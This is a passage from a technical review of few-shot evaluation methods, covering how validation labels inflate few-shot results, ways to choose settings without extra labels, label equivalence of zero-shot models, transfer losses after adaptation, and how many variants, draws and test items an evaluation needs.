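Full fine-tuning doesn't always fail with few examples. Luo and colleagues compared adaptation methods on 6,000 small image-classification tasks and found that more elaborate methods often had a negligible advantage over it. They had expected full fine-tuning to overfit, but it didn't, and it changed each weight only slightly. The failure on proteins may therefore be due as much to the squared-error objective and the training settings as to the number of weights.

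### Labels hidden in the choice of settings

Every form of adaptation involves choices, such as the wording of a prompt, the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps. If a team makes these choices using a large labelled set from the target variant, a "16-shot" result may depend on hundreds of labels.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) gives the standard description of this problem, which separates three cases by the data developers have. In tuned few-shot learning, they choose settings on a large validation set. In true few-shot learning, they have only the support set. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, they have the support set and data from other tasks.

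To measure the difference, the researchers tested language models on recalling facts, such as where Dante was born. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they had about 12 prompts and five labelled examples. They chose a prompt using only the five examples, either by cross-validation or by a related method that predicts each example from the ones before it. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. Part of that gap is luck, because the researchers identified the best prompts by their test scores.

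ADAPET fine-tunes a language model on 32 examples per task. Over eight tasks, it scored 77.2 with whichever of 16 combinations of settings did best on the validation set. It scored 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation within the support set, while choosing at random would have given 73.9 on average.

This was below the published scores of two older methods, 74.1 and 76.8, which ADAPET had appeared to beat. Perez and colleagues conclude that validation labels can create a false appearance of progress. But they didn't retest the older methods under the same rule, so those scores may be too high as well.

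The language models in this study date from 2019 and 2020, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. But validation labels still count towards the budget, and they can far outnumber the training examples. Teufel and colleagues point out that two earlier protein methods needed 128 measured mutants for validation alone, more than fit on a standard 96-well plate. With 16 training mutants as well, such a method has a total budget of k = 144.

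Recent work still relies on large validation sets. *LAMP* (2026) adapts image models by combining predictions from several of their layers. In one experiment, the researchers drew ten support sets of four images per class from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten classes. They chose the settings on 540 validation images per class, so they used 5,400 labelled images in addition to the 40 in each support set. With this validation set, the method beat a simpler baseline by 5.3 percentage points on one image model and 6.7 on another. With only one validation image per class, the search for settings defaulted to the baseline in 19 of 20 cases.

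### Choosing settings without extra labels

**Cross-validation within the support set** uses the same labels for training and for choosing. Zhou and colleagues used it to decide how long to train:

1. Split the support set at random into a training part and a validation part. With fewer than 50 mutants, each part gets half. With more, the training part gets three quarters.
2. Train for up to 500 steps, and check the correlation on the validation part every five steps.
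3. Repeat this for five random splits, and find the number of steps with the best average correlation.
4. Train the original model on the whole support set for that number of steps.

Choosing settings by cross-validation can't work with one example per class, because there is nothing to split. Luo and colleagues add that it reduces the number of training examples during the search. With ten examples per class, five-fold cross-validation trains on only eight, and the best settings for eight may not be the best for ten.

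**Choosing on source variants** extends holding out whole variants for validation. The team draws k examples from each held-out source variant, adapts the model to them with each candidate setting and scores the results on the variant's other examples. It then adapts the model to the target using the setting with the best average score across the held-out variants. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes a similar idea, out-of-distribution validation, in which the validation data resemble neither the training data nor the test data. Choosing settings on source variants uses no target labels, but the best settings for those variants may not suit the target.

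**Averaging over settings** removes the need to choose one. Luo and colleagues adapt the model once for each of several settings and combine the predictions. Someone still has to decide which settings to include, and each one adds computation.

| Way of choosing | Target labels beyond the support set | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Large target validation set | Often hundreds or thousands | ADAPET scored 77.2 |
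| Cross-validation within the support set | None | ADAPET scored 73.0; methods in the MixPro study mostly stayed within 10% of their results with a large validation set |
| Source variants treated as new | None | Not measured directly, but the best number of passes through the data ranged from 10 to 50 across six image datasets |
| Averaging over settings | None | 70.7% accuracy on EuroSAT, against 71.0% for the best single setting and 60.0% for the average one |

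The results for cross-validation differ partly because the studies tested different methods. ADAPET fine-tunes a large language model, while Xue and colleagues compared methods that mostly train a linear layer. MixPro remained the best of these when every method used cross-validation, so the ranking was more robust than the scores.

Averaging looks promising because it came close to the best single setting without requiring anyone to know that setting in advance. On a second dataset, of aircraft, it reached 63.3%, compared with 61.9% for the best single setting. But these results come from one image model with one labelled image per class.

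A team can also make the zero-shot model the default. *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned the last layer of an image model and used validation sets of different sizes to choose among the resulting versions. With 32 or fewer validation shots, the usual rule of picking the version with the best validation score did worse than the zero-shot model. A rule that also considered how far the weights had moved from the zero-shot model did better. With 64 or more shots, the two rules did about equally well.

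*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) retrieves related images from outside the target data to decide when to stop training. Using these images alone meant stopping after the first pass, while using accuracy on the support set meant stopping after the last. The method therefore combines the two scores.

### Using the labels to choose a model

A laboratory can also use its few labels to choose among existing zero-shot models without fitting any of them. Harding-Larsen, Lax and colleagues (2026), in *PRIZM*, did this with 25 protein models, some of them in several sizes. These models use different information, such as the protein's sequence, its structure or related natural sequences, and none is best for every protein.

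PRIZM first has each model score the mutants that the laboratory has measured. It then rates the model by adding two numbers:

rating = |ρ| + (AP − b) / (1 − b)

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and the measurements. AP is average precision, which measures how well the model ranks the good mutants at the top. The share of good mutants is b, which is also the AP that a random ranking would get. If ρ = 0.4, AP = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the rating is 0.4 + 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.83. The laboratory then uses the highest-rated model to rank unmeasured mutants.

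PRIZM uses labelled mutants to choose a model and changes no weights. Those labels still count towards the few-shot budget, so choosing with 20 labelled mutants means k = 20. To calculate the gain, evaluators need to compare the chosen model with a default selected without those labels, such as the model with the best average on other proteins.

Harding-Larsen and colleagues tested PRIZM on ten ProteinGym experiments. They drew between 10 and 200 labelled mutants, used them to choose a model, and scored that model on the whole experiment, repeating this 100 times for each sample size. About 20 labels were enough to separate good models from poor ones in eight of the ten experiments, and a ninth needed 30. With about 50 labels, the chosen model was generally close to the best one. PRIZM identified the best model in seven experiments, using between 50 and 200 labels.

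However, separating the best-rated model from the worst-rated is an easy test. A laboratory would learn more from how often PRIZM beats the default model, which needs no labels. The test sets also included the mutants used to choose the model. This probably inflates the scores less than it would for a fitted model, since PRIZM can only pick from a short list, but leaving those mutants out would have been simple.

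Chance also limits how small the label budget can be. Even if a model's scores are unrelated to the measurements, the observed correlation with k labels has a standard deviation of about 1 / √(k − 1), which is 0.38 with 8 labels, 0.23 with 20 and 0.14 with 50. With 25 models to choose from, one may look good by luck. PRIZM ignores the sign of the correlation by default, so a chance correlation in either direction can make a useless model look good.

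The researchers then used PRIZM in two laboratory projects. For an enzyme that breaks down sucrose, they had 68 measured mutants and combined the rankings from three highly rated models. Three of the top five mutants were already in their data. They made the other two, which raised the melting temperature by about 0.3 °C and 3.0 °C. The second was better than any mutant in the original data.

For another enzyme they had only eight measured mutants. They used the chosen model and expert judgement to pick seven new ones, and three were 10% to 20% more active than the original enzyme. This is weak evidence for the selection step, because eight labels are very few, the experts influenced the result, and they didn't compare these mutants with ones picked by another model.

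Choosing a model needs less data than fitting one because it only compares a few dozen fixed rankings, but the result can never be better than the best model on the list, whereas a fitted model can. The FSFP results suggest that fitting can help with only 20 labels, but the two studies used different experiments and measures. A direct comparison would give both methods the same 20 mutants and score them on the same query set.

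## Measuring what the new examples add

A few-shot score reflects both what a model learned from its source variants and what it learned from the k target examples. To separate the two, evaluators need other scores on the same query set.

### Three comparisons

Suppose a model scores 0.46 on a new cell line after adaptation on ten knockdowns. The laboratory then scores three alternatives:

| Alternative | Score | Lead of the adapted model | What the lead measures |
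|---|---|---|---|
| The same model at k = 0 | 0.40 | 0.06 | What the ten examples added (the gain) |
| The same kind of model, trained only on the ten examples | 0.15 | 0.31 | What training on other cell lines added |
| The average over source lines, shifted to fit the ten examples | 0.45 | 0.01 | What the model added to a simple use of the same data |

The last row shows that the laboratory could have done almost as well with an average and a small correction. Without that row, the model would look like a clear success. The simple baseline must receive the same ten examples as the model, because otherwise part of the model's lead would come from the extra labels.

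How much source training helps can depend on the fine-tuning method. In *TrialJev*, Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains (2026) fine-tuned language models on 9,302 labelled pairs to judge whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Their smallest model, which scores the possible answers without writing any text, was 54.3% accurate, worse than the 56.5% it would get by always answering "eligible". When the same model started from weights already trained on clinical notes, it reached 70.7%, so the clinical training seemed to add 16 percentage points. But an ordinary version that learned to write its answer reached 74.1% without any clinical training, so the task didn't require that training, even though it helped the scoring model.

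To measure the gain from adaptation, the model must have the same starting weights in both evaluations. At one model size, Ibrahim and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned version but fine-tuned the base version. They warn that the difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

Even when two models share the same starting weights, interpreting the difference between them depends on where the labels came from. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on grading essays for critical thinking. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score from 0.222 to 0.353, a difference that model size can't explain. But the labels came from essays graded with other rubrics (sets of marking criteria), so the gain measures the value of source labels, with k = 0 both before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy rose much less, from 0.372 to 0.399. The paper attributes the improvement to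 the model learning to use the full range of grades, which is partly a matter of answer format.

### Why TriFit's lead is not the value of labels

*TriFit* (Cho, 2026) presents a model that predicts whether a mutation damages a protein. The model reached an AUROC of 0.897 on ProteinGym, compared with 0.769 for ESM3, the best zero-shot model in the comparison. We can't attribute the difference of 0.128 to labels alone, because TriFit builds on a different pretrained model, ESM-2, and also uses features that describe the protein's shape and flexibility.

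The paper's other results allow a closer comparison:

| Model | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | None | 0.744 |
| Classifier on ESM-2's sequence features | About 417,000 mutants | 0.874 |
| TriFit, with shape and flexibility added | About 417,000 mutants | 0.897 |

Labels seem to account for most of TriFit's lead over ESM-2, and the extra features for about 0.02. However, TriFit used ProteinGym's random folds, and the labels would probably add less at positions missing from training. It is also unclear whether Cho averaged scores over proteins in the same way for every model, and the choice of averaging method made a large difference in the PROTAC study.

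For each zero-shot model, Cho reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. This uses the test labels to decide whether a high score means a harmful mutation or a harmless one. Doing so can only raise the zero-shot models' scores, so it doesn't explain TriFit's lead, but it means those scores aren't strictly zero-shot. Because the comparison uses 417,000 labels, it also can't show what 20 or 100 would add.

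### BiPert's learning curves

The November 2026 paper *How Far Can Linear Go?* gives results at several budgets. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured changes in gene activity, averaged over the four held-out cell lines.

The source average (the mean response to the same knockdown in the other three lines) uses no responses from the target line, so its score is 0.320 at every budget.

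BiPert-FS, the few-shot version, adds a penalised correction to this average. It works with 30 patterns of gene activity that are common in the source lines:

prediction = ȳ + Φb + Φ(C − I)Φᵀȳ

Here ȳ is the source average for the knockdown and Φ contains the 30 patterns. The shift b adds the same change to every prediction, while the table C rescales and mixes the patterns already present in ȳ. If b is zero and C is the identity I, which leaves the patterns unchanged, the prediction is ȳ. The source average is therefore the model's zero-shot prediction, and the difference between the two scores is the gain from the new examples.

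Ten knockdowns provide only 300 numbers to estimate the 900 entries of C, so a penalty keeps C close to I. The researchers chose the penalty's strength by treating each source line as a new one, so this choice used no target labels.

Ordinary BiPert is more flexible. It uses the observed knockdowns to learn how strongly each of 2,000 genes responds to each of 30 patterns, fitting 60,000 numbers without a penalty. It can't make predictions without target examples, so the table compares it with the source average instead of giving a gain.

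| Observed knockdowns | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPert-FS (penalised correction) | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.366 |
| Gain over its zero-shot score | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| BiPert (flexible fit) | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.369 | 0.395 |
| Lead over the source average | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.075 |

BiPert-FS gets three quarters of its gain from the first ten knockdowns. The other 90 add 0.011, which is no more than the standard deviation across random splits (about 0.012). BiPert improves by 0.063 over the same range.

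BiPert-FS leads by 0.010 at 25 knockdowns and trails by 0.007 at 50, so straight lines between these points would cross at about 40. But both differences are smaller than the spread across splits, so the exact crossover budget is uncertain. The differences at 10 and 100 knockdowns are about twice the spread. Between those budgets, the table gives little reason to prefer either method. Both methods were tested on the same splits, so the difference between them may vary less than each score does, but the paper doesn't report how much it varies.

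With ten knockdowns, the shift b alone raised the score to 0.347, most of the way to 0.355. With 100, the shift alone raised the average from 0.320 to 0.353, but this was entirely due to one cell line, RPE1, whose score rose from 0.360 to 0.517. These figures imply that the other three lines lost about 0.008 on average. RPE1 is the only one of the four that isn't a cancer line, which may be why it differs from the source average, though the researchers didn't test this.

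Other measures didn't improve. In RPE1, the shift lowered the discrimination score from 0.312 to 0.141. Over all four lines, the full BiPert-FS correction with 100 knockdowns scored 0.261, compared with 0.266 for the source average. The labels helped the model predict the typical response in a new line, but not how the response to each knockdown differed from it.

No method in the table uses only the target line's own knockdowns. The simplest such method would predict the average of the ten observed responses for every other knockdown. In RPE1, this might do nearly as well as the shifted source average, which would mean that the data from other lines contributed little to the correlation there.

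### How many labels a zero-shot score is worth

A difference of 0.05 in a score is hard to weigh against the cost of collecting data. Label equivalence expresses a zero-shot score as a number of labels instead. If method A is zero-shot and method B learns from n labelled target examples, the label equivalence of A is:

n* = the smallest n for which s_B(n) ≥ s_A(0)

This is a crossover budget with one flat curve, because the zero-shot model's performance doesn't change with the number of new labels. If B needs n* = 400 labels to match the zero-shot model and each label costs $5, using the zero-shot model saves about $2,000.

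*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao, 2021) compares fine-tuning a language model with and without a written description of the task. The description was often worth hundreds of labelled examples, and about 3,500 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Sometimes no number of labels is enough for a small model to match a much larger one. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (2021) compared a fine-tuned model of 800 million parameters with GPT-3, which is over 200 times larger and had only a few examples in its prompt. On the yes/no questions in BoolQ, 96 additional labels made up for the difference in size. On open questions, which a model must answer without a passage to read, the smaller model never caught up, so n* doesn't exist.

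Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labels small fine-tuned models needed to beat larger prompted ones. They report a lower threshold, at which the small model is better on average, and a higher one, at which its mean score minus one standard deviation exceeds the large model's mean plus one standard deviation.

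| Task | Labels to win on average | Labels to win despite variation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 30 | 50 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry (DBPedia) | 40 | 40 |
| Positive or negative review (SST2) | 350 | 900 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 4,250 | 6,000 |

The large models had no worked examples in these comparisons. When the prompts included them, the lower threshold for SST2 rose from 350 to 9,000 labels. Pecher and colleagues report an average of about 100 labels, but that figure would badly mislead someone working on a task like BoolQ. Their large models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, and a small model would probably need more labels to match today's best models.

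### EventGPT and the unit of a label

In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained a model to predict the next event in bank customers' histories. Without separate labels, the model can then estimate which customers will make a certain kind of transaction for the first time in the coming month. Its AUROC ranged from about 0.78 to 0.92 across five kinds of transaction.

To find the label equivalence, Burakov trained a standard method, gradient boosting, on 114 hand-designed features of each client's history. Each training set had 10,000 negative examples and a varying number of positives, meaning months in which a client did make the transaction for the first time. For the most common of the five kinds, EventGPT scored 0.905 with no labels. Gradient boosting gave these results:

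| Labelled positives | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.815 | 0.847 | 0.875 | 0.897 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

It passed EventGPT somewhere between 50 and 100 positives. Across the five kinds, it needed between about 50 and 400.

These figures leave out the 10,000 negatives, which also count towards the budget k. When Burakov drew clients and months at random instead, gradient boosting needed 10,000 to 300,000 labelled months to catch up on four kinds of transaction, and still trailed on the fifth at 300,000. Most of those labels were negative, because first transactions of these kinds are rare. The same model could therefore be described as worth 100 labels or 30,000, and which figure is more useful depends on whether a team pays for every label or only has to find the positives.

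A simple baseline also did well without labels. It estimates how often a client's recent events lead to the target transaction, then multiplies this by the client's recent activity. On three of the five kinds of transaction, its score was within two standard errors of EventGPT's, so little of the saving in labels there can be attributed to the pretrained model. EventGPT scored clearly higher on the other two, by 0.057 and 0.095. In a wider test of 74 kinds, EventGPT was clearly better on 48 and clearly worse on 7.

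In the same-model control, by contrast, a simple classifier trained with labels on EventGPT's own features scored about 0.045 higher than EventGPT's zero-shot predictions on two kinds of transaction. On the other three, the labels made no consistent difference.

The experiment tests EventGPT on new clients but not on new kinds of event, because its training data included these kinds of transaction from other clients. A bank could also derive the labels automatically from the same records, so EventGPT mainly saves the work of building features and a separate model for each question.

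### The personal-data curves

Labelling takes more work when people have to mark the labels in text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested OpenAI's model for finding personal data such as names, addresses and account numbers. It compared the model's zero-shot F1 score with the F1 score of XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller language model, after fine-tuning on different numbers of labelled examples.

| Test data | Filter, zero-shot | XLM-RoBERTa, 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
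|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, English | 0.855 | 0.634 | 0.888 | 0.919 |
| Financial, English | 0.554 | 0.288 | 0.676 | 0.732 |
| Medical, English | 0.464 | 0.358 | 0.444 | 0.473 |
| Customer support, French | 0.620 | 0.756 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Customer support, German | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Customer support, Spanish | 0.645 | 0.760 | 0.849 | 0.863 |

Uppala puts the crossovers at about 100, 500 or 1,000 labels, depending on the data. These are the smallest label counts tested at which XLM-RoBERTa was ahead, so the true crossovers could be lower. They lie between 100 and 500 labels for the general and financial data, and could be well below 100 for customer support.

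The two models were also scored by different rules. The filter had to mark the exact start and end of each item, while XLM-RoBERTa received credit for any overlap. This difference could easily account for XLM-RoBERTa's lead of 0.009 on medical text, where even 3,592 labels raised its score only to 0.477. It is less likely to explain the whole lead of 0.227 in German, but only rescoring both models by the same rule could show how much it contributed.

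The result also depends on the task. XLM-RoBERTa was only detecting whether a piece of text was personal data. When it also had to classify the text into one of 17 types, its score on the general data with 100 labels fell from 0.634 to 0.360, probably because it had only about six examples of each type.

Label equivalence also depends on the zero-shot model. GPT-4o scored 0.702 on the medical data without labelled examples, and XLM-RoBERTa scored well below that at every label count tested. On the general data, GPT-4o scored 0.543, which XLM-RoBERTa passed with 100 labels. A claim that zero-shot detection is worth a certain number of labels therefore needs to specify both models, the data and the scoring rule.

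### When every zero-shot score is at the floor

Label equivalence for a zero-shot score is not very informative if the model fails completely at k = 0, because two models that both fail there can still differ greatly in how quickly they learn from new examples.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small language models on 10,000 arithmetic problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They held out every problem that used zero as a number or had zero as its answer. The models still saw the digit 0 at the end of answers such as 10, so the symbol wasn't new to them. None of the models learned to solve the held-out problems, whether or not they had first trained on ordinary text.

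The researchers then repeated the training with between 1 and 1,024 examples involving zero. The model that had first trained on text solved over 60% of the test problems with 64 such examples and over 90% with 1,024. The model without text training also improved but needed more examples to reach the same accuracy.

To measure the difference, Zeng and colleagues took the text-trained model's accuracy at each budget and estimated how many examples the other model needed to match it:

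reduction = 1 − (examples needed with text training) / (examples needed without it)

Text training reduced the number of examples needed for the same performance by an average of 48.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.2% to 55.9% over five training runs. At that rate, 64 examples with text training work about as well as 124 without it. Text training would have appeared to make no difference if only the zero-shot test had been run.

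The researchers filtered out arithmetic symbols and nearly all digits, except in common dates and times, so the model is unlikely to have already trained on arithmetic problems. But they converted many numerals into words instead of deleting them, so it may have learned something about numbers from words such as "ten". The experiment therefore shows that text training helped, but not whether the benefit came from general language skill or knowledge of number words.

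The digit 0 was also an unusually hard case. When the researchers held out other digits, the model generalised best to those in the middle of the range and worst to 0 and 9. A failure at k = 0 on one held-out variant may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

### Does zero-shot rank predict rank after training?

A team with many candidate models may want to adapt only those with the best zero-shot scores. This works only if the ranking stays roughly the same after training.

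Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PFMBench*, compared protein models on both a zero-shot test and a trained test. The zero-shot test was ProteinGym, where models rank mutants. For the trained test, the researchers added a small network to each model and counted the tasks, out of eight, on which it beat ESM-2. These tasks included predicting where a protein is found in the cell and which reaction an enzyme speeds up. The last column shows results for a ninth task, protein stability, which the researchers left out of the count because the models learned it poorly.

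| Model | ProteinGym, zero-shot | Tasks won against ESM-2 after training | Stability, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaProt | 0.451 | 4 of 8 | 0.248 |
| VenusPLM | 0.440 | 4 of 8 | 0.339 |
| ESM-2 | 0.439 | – | 0.321 |
| ESM-C | 0.434 | 3 of 8 | 0.300 |
| DPLM | 0.429 | 3 of 8 | 0.294 |
| ESM3 | 0.414 | 1 of 8 | 0.157 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 0.398 | 4 of 8 | 0.331 |
| ProTrek | 0.359 | 6 of 8 | 0.049 |
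| ProtGPT2 | 0.190 | 1 of 8 | 0.148 |

ProTrek ranked eighth of nine in the zero-shot test but first on the most tasks after training. The rank correlation between the first two columns of scores is only about 0.2, and slightly negative without ProtGPT2. Gao and colleagues conclude that zero-shot results on ProteinGym do not reliably predict performance after training.

Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the tasks changed along with the training. A model that ranks mutants well may simply be worse at predicting where proteins are located in a cell. Stability is the closest of these tasks to ProteinGym, since the benchmark classes it as a mutation task. Its rank correlation with the zero-shot scores is about 0.55, though nine models are too few to estimate this precisely. This suggests that zero-shot rank is more informative when the task stays the same.

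The ranking after training also depends on how the team adapts the models. ProTrek's stability score was 0.049 with the added network but 0.278 with LoRA, while ESM-2 scored about 0.32 with both. If a team has the resources, it should therefore adapt several candidates, including some with mediocre zero-shot scores, and count any target labels it uses to choose between them.

### What adaptation costs elsewhere

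Adapting a model to one variant can make it worse on others. Image researchers often measure this with the base-to-novel protocol. They split the classes in a dataset into two halves, adapt the model to labelled images of the "base" classes, and test it on both halves. Adaptation uses no labelled images of the "novel" classes, so any change in accuracy on them is a side effect of adapting to the base classes.

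*Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this protocol to CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". An earlier method, CoOp, keeps CLIP's weights fixed and replaces the words "a photo of a" with numbers learned from the labelled images. The paper's own method, EvoPrompt, learns additional inputs for many of CLIP's layers and penalises changes in how CLIP represents pictures and text. The table gives average percentage accuracy over 11 datasets, with 16 labelled images per base class.

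| Method | Base classes | Change from CLIP | Novel classes | Change from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 69.34 | – | 74.22 | – |
| CoOp | 82.69 | +13.35 | 63.22 | −11.00 |
| EvoPrompt | 85.90 | +16.56 | 78.35 | +4.13 |

Compared with zero-shot CLIP, CoOp gained 13 points of accuracy on the classes it was adapted to (base) and lost 11 on the others (novel). The comparison is essential because the novel classes were easier to begin with. Subtracting CoOp's novel score from its base score would give 19 points instead of the 11 it lost. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies doesn't show the change, since it is 71.7 for both CLIP and CoOp.

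EvoPrompt improved on both base and novel classes, so a loss of transfer isn't inevitable. On ImageNet, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 76.45% to 77.98% on base classes and from 70.98% to 72.10% on novel ones. The penalty strength EvoPrompt used was also the best for novel classes of the four it reports. Choosing it from those results would have meant using some labels from the novel classes, but the four settings differed by less than one point.

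CoOp lost accuracy on new classes, but not on familiar classes shown in a new style. After training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on four other datasets of ImageNet classes, including one of sketches, where it scored 47.99% against CLIP's 46.15%.

A developer who measures accuracy only on the adapted variant won't notice the damage. Zhang and colleagues tracked another method, MaPLe, during training on ImageNet. After a certain point, its accuracy kept rising on base classes but fell on novel classes. Developers can set aside some classes to find this point, but finding it with the novel test classes would use up target labels.

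The loss can also be limited to some abilities. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model to grade text, then tested it on data outside the fine-tuning domain. After fine-tuning, the model's grades agreed slightly better with the reference grades on qualities such as conciseness and readability, but worse on most others, including factual accuracy. The paper recommends using large models without fine-tuning when the only labelled data come from another domain.

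In the cell-line example, the laboratory could score the model before and after adaptation on its source lines and on another new line that provided no support examples. A drop in those scores matters if the laboratory has to use one adapted model for every line, but much less if it stores the adaptation separately from the original weights, as LoRA and learned prompts allow, because it can then use the adapted version only for the line it was made for.

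## How many variants, draws and test items are enough

Researchers who measure a gain of 0.06 on one new cell line want to know whether the next one will show a similar gain. Repeating the experiment could give a different result for four reasons.

| What could have been different | How to reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The held-out variants | Test on more variants |
| The support examples | Repeat the draw for each variant |
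| The training seed, which fixes the random choices in training | Train again with other seeds |
| The test items | Use a larger query set |

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured two of these separately. Their models had to detect images from classes missing from training. For each of five choices of missing classes from a set of handwritten digits, they trained with 100 different seeds. Scores differed between the five choices but also varied considerably between seeds for the same choice. A team that ran each choice once couldn't have told the two effects apart.

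The effects can also depend on one another. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, varied one factor, such as the order of the examples in a prompt, while holding the others fixed, then repeated this under many settings of the other factors and averaged the results. They found that language models were not consistently sensitive to the order of the examples. They argue that earlier studies, which had reported consistent sensitivity, had attributed the effects of other factors to order.

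### Why three variants give three observations

*FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) is a few-shot benchmark for language processing that includes three tasks missing from training. Each task has 90 few-shot episodes (each a support set with its own query set), with about 470 test examples per episode. The total of roughly 127,000 predictions is enough to measure accuracy on these three tasks precisely. But more predictions on the same tasks wouldn't show whether a method that happens to suit all three would fail on a fourth.

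Improvement on all three of three variants is weak evidence that a method generalises, because a method equally likely to help or harm on any variant would still help on all three with probability (1/2)³ = 0.125. With five variants, the probability of helping on all of them falls to 0.031. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) notes that with three training seeds, a sign test can't reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05 even if all three agree, and that testing on more prompts doesn't add independent training runs.

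In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on a set of school maths problems made from templates. Each template produces many versions of one problem, so it corresponds to a variant. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and calculated a language model's accuracy on them. The standard deviation of this accuracy was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

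A formula from survey research explains most of this. If each variant contributes m items, and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same variant, then N items are worth about:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ was 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates count as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 13 independent ones. The formula still underestimates the difference because the draws from 100 templates used a large share of all available templates, which made their results unusually stable.

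The correlation can be much lower. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Qiu found that differences between software projects typically explained only about 3% of the variation in results. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. A team therefore needs to estimate how much results differ between its variants, which it can often do from earlier results.

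Adding items without allowing for these differences can make an interval more misleading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied evaluations in which a language model grades the answers. The results depend on the grader and the wording of its prompt. The usual standard errors omit this source of variation and were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. As the number of items grew, the usual 95% intervals became less likely to contain the true value, because they narrowed around an estimate that still depended on one grader and one prompt.

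### A formula for the mean gain

Suppose a team tests V variants, draws R support sets for each, and scores all the adapted models for a variant on the same n items. The variance of the mean gain is approximately:

σ²_variant / V + σ²_draw / (V·R) + σ²_item / (V·n)

The first term comes from real differences in gain between variants, the second from random variation between draws, and the third from the choice of test items. Only adding variants reduces all three. More draws don't reduce the third term, because every draw for a variant uses the same test items.

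Take standard deviations of 0.10 between variants, 0.05 between draws and 0.5 between items, with 200 items per variant. If each item is marked right or wrong, an item standard deviation of 0.5 means that adaptation changes about a quarter of the results. With five variants and five draws each, the variance is:

0.01 / 5 + 0.0025 / 25 + 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.00235

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.048. With 20 variants and one draw each, it is about 0.026, and the team needs 20 adaptation runs instead of 25.

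| Variants | Draws per variant | Items per variant | Adaptation runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5,000 | 15 | 0.059 | ± 0.26 |
| 5 | 5 | 200 | 25 | 0.048 | ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 200 | 5 | 0.052 | ± 0.15 |
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 20 | 0.026 | ± 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.030 | ± 0.06 |

The first design scores 15,000 different items but has the widest interval. If the team treated those items as independent observations of transfer, it would calculate a standard error of 0.5 / √15,000 ≈ 0.004, which is about 14 times too small. The second and last designs each use 1,000 items in total, but the last spreads them over more variants, and its interval is less than half as wide.

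The intervals use the t distribution with V − 1 degrees of freedom because the team estimates the spread between variants from the same few variants. This multiplies the standard error by 4.3 for three variants and by 2.1 for twenty. Even these intervals can be unreliable when there are few groups (here, variants) or the groups differ greatly, according to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022).

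A spread of 0.10 between variants is plausible. In the BiPert experiment, one of the four cell lines produced the whole mean gain of 0.033 from shifting the source average. The standard deviation of the gain across lines was at least 0.08, so a 95% interval for the mean gain runs from about −0.10 to 0.16. The experiment therefore can't establish that the shift would help on a typical new line.

Extra draws are worthwhile when new variants are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of draws per variant is:

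R = √[ (σ²_draw × cost of a variant) / ((σ²_variant + σ²_item / n) × cost of a run) ]

If adding a cell line costs 20 times as much as one adaptation run, the example gives R ≈ 2. A very small support set also requires more draws if results vary greatly with the examples in it.

The formula has no separate term for the training seed. If the team uses a new seed for each draw, the draw term includes the seed's effect on adaptation. But if every run starts from the same source model, the results apply only to that model, and retraining it could change every result. The variants should also be independent. Two closely related cell lines provide less information than two unrelated ones. When a team holds out each line in turn, the training sets overlap, so the results aren't fully independent.

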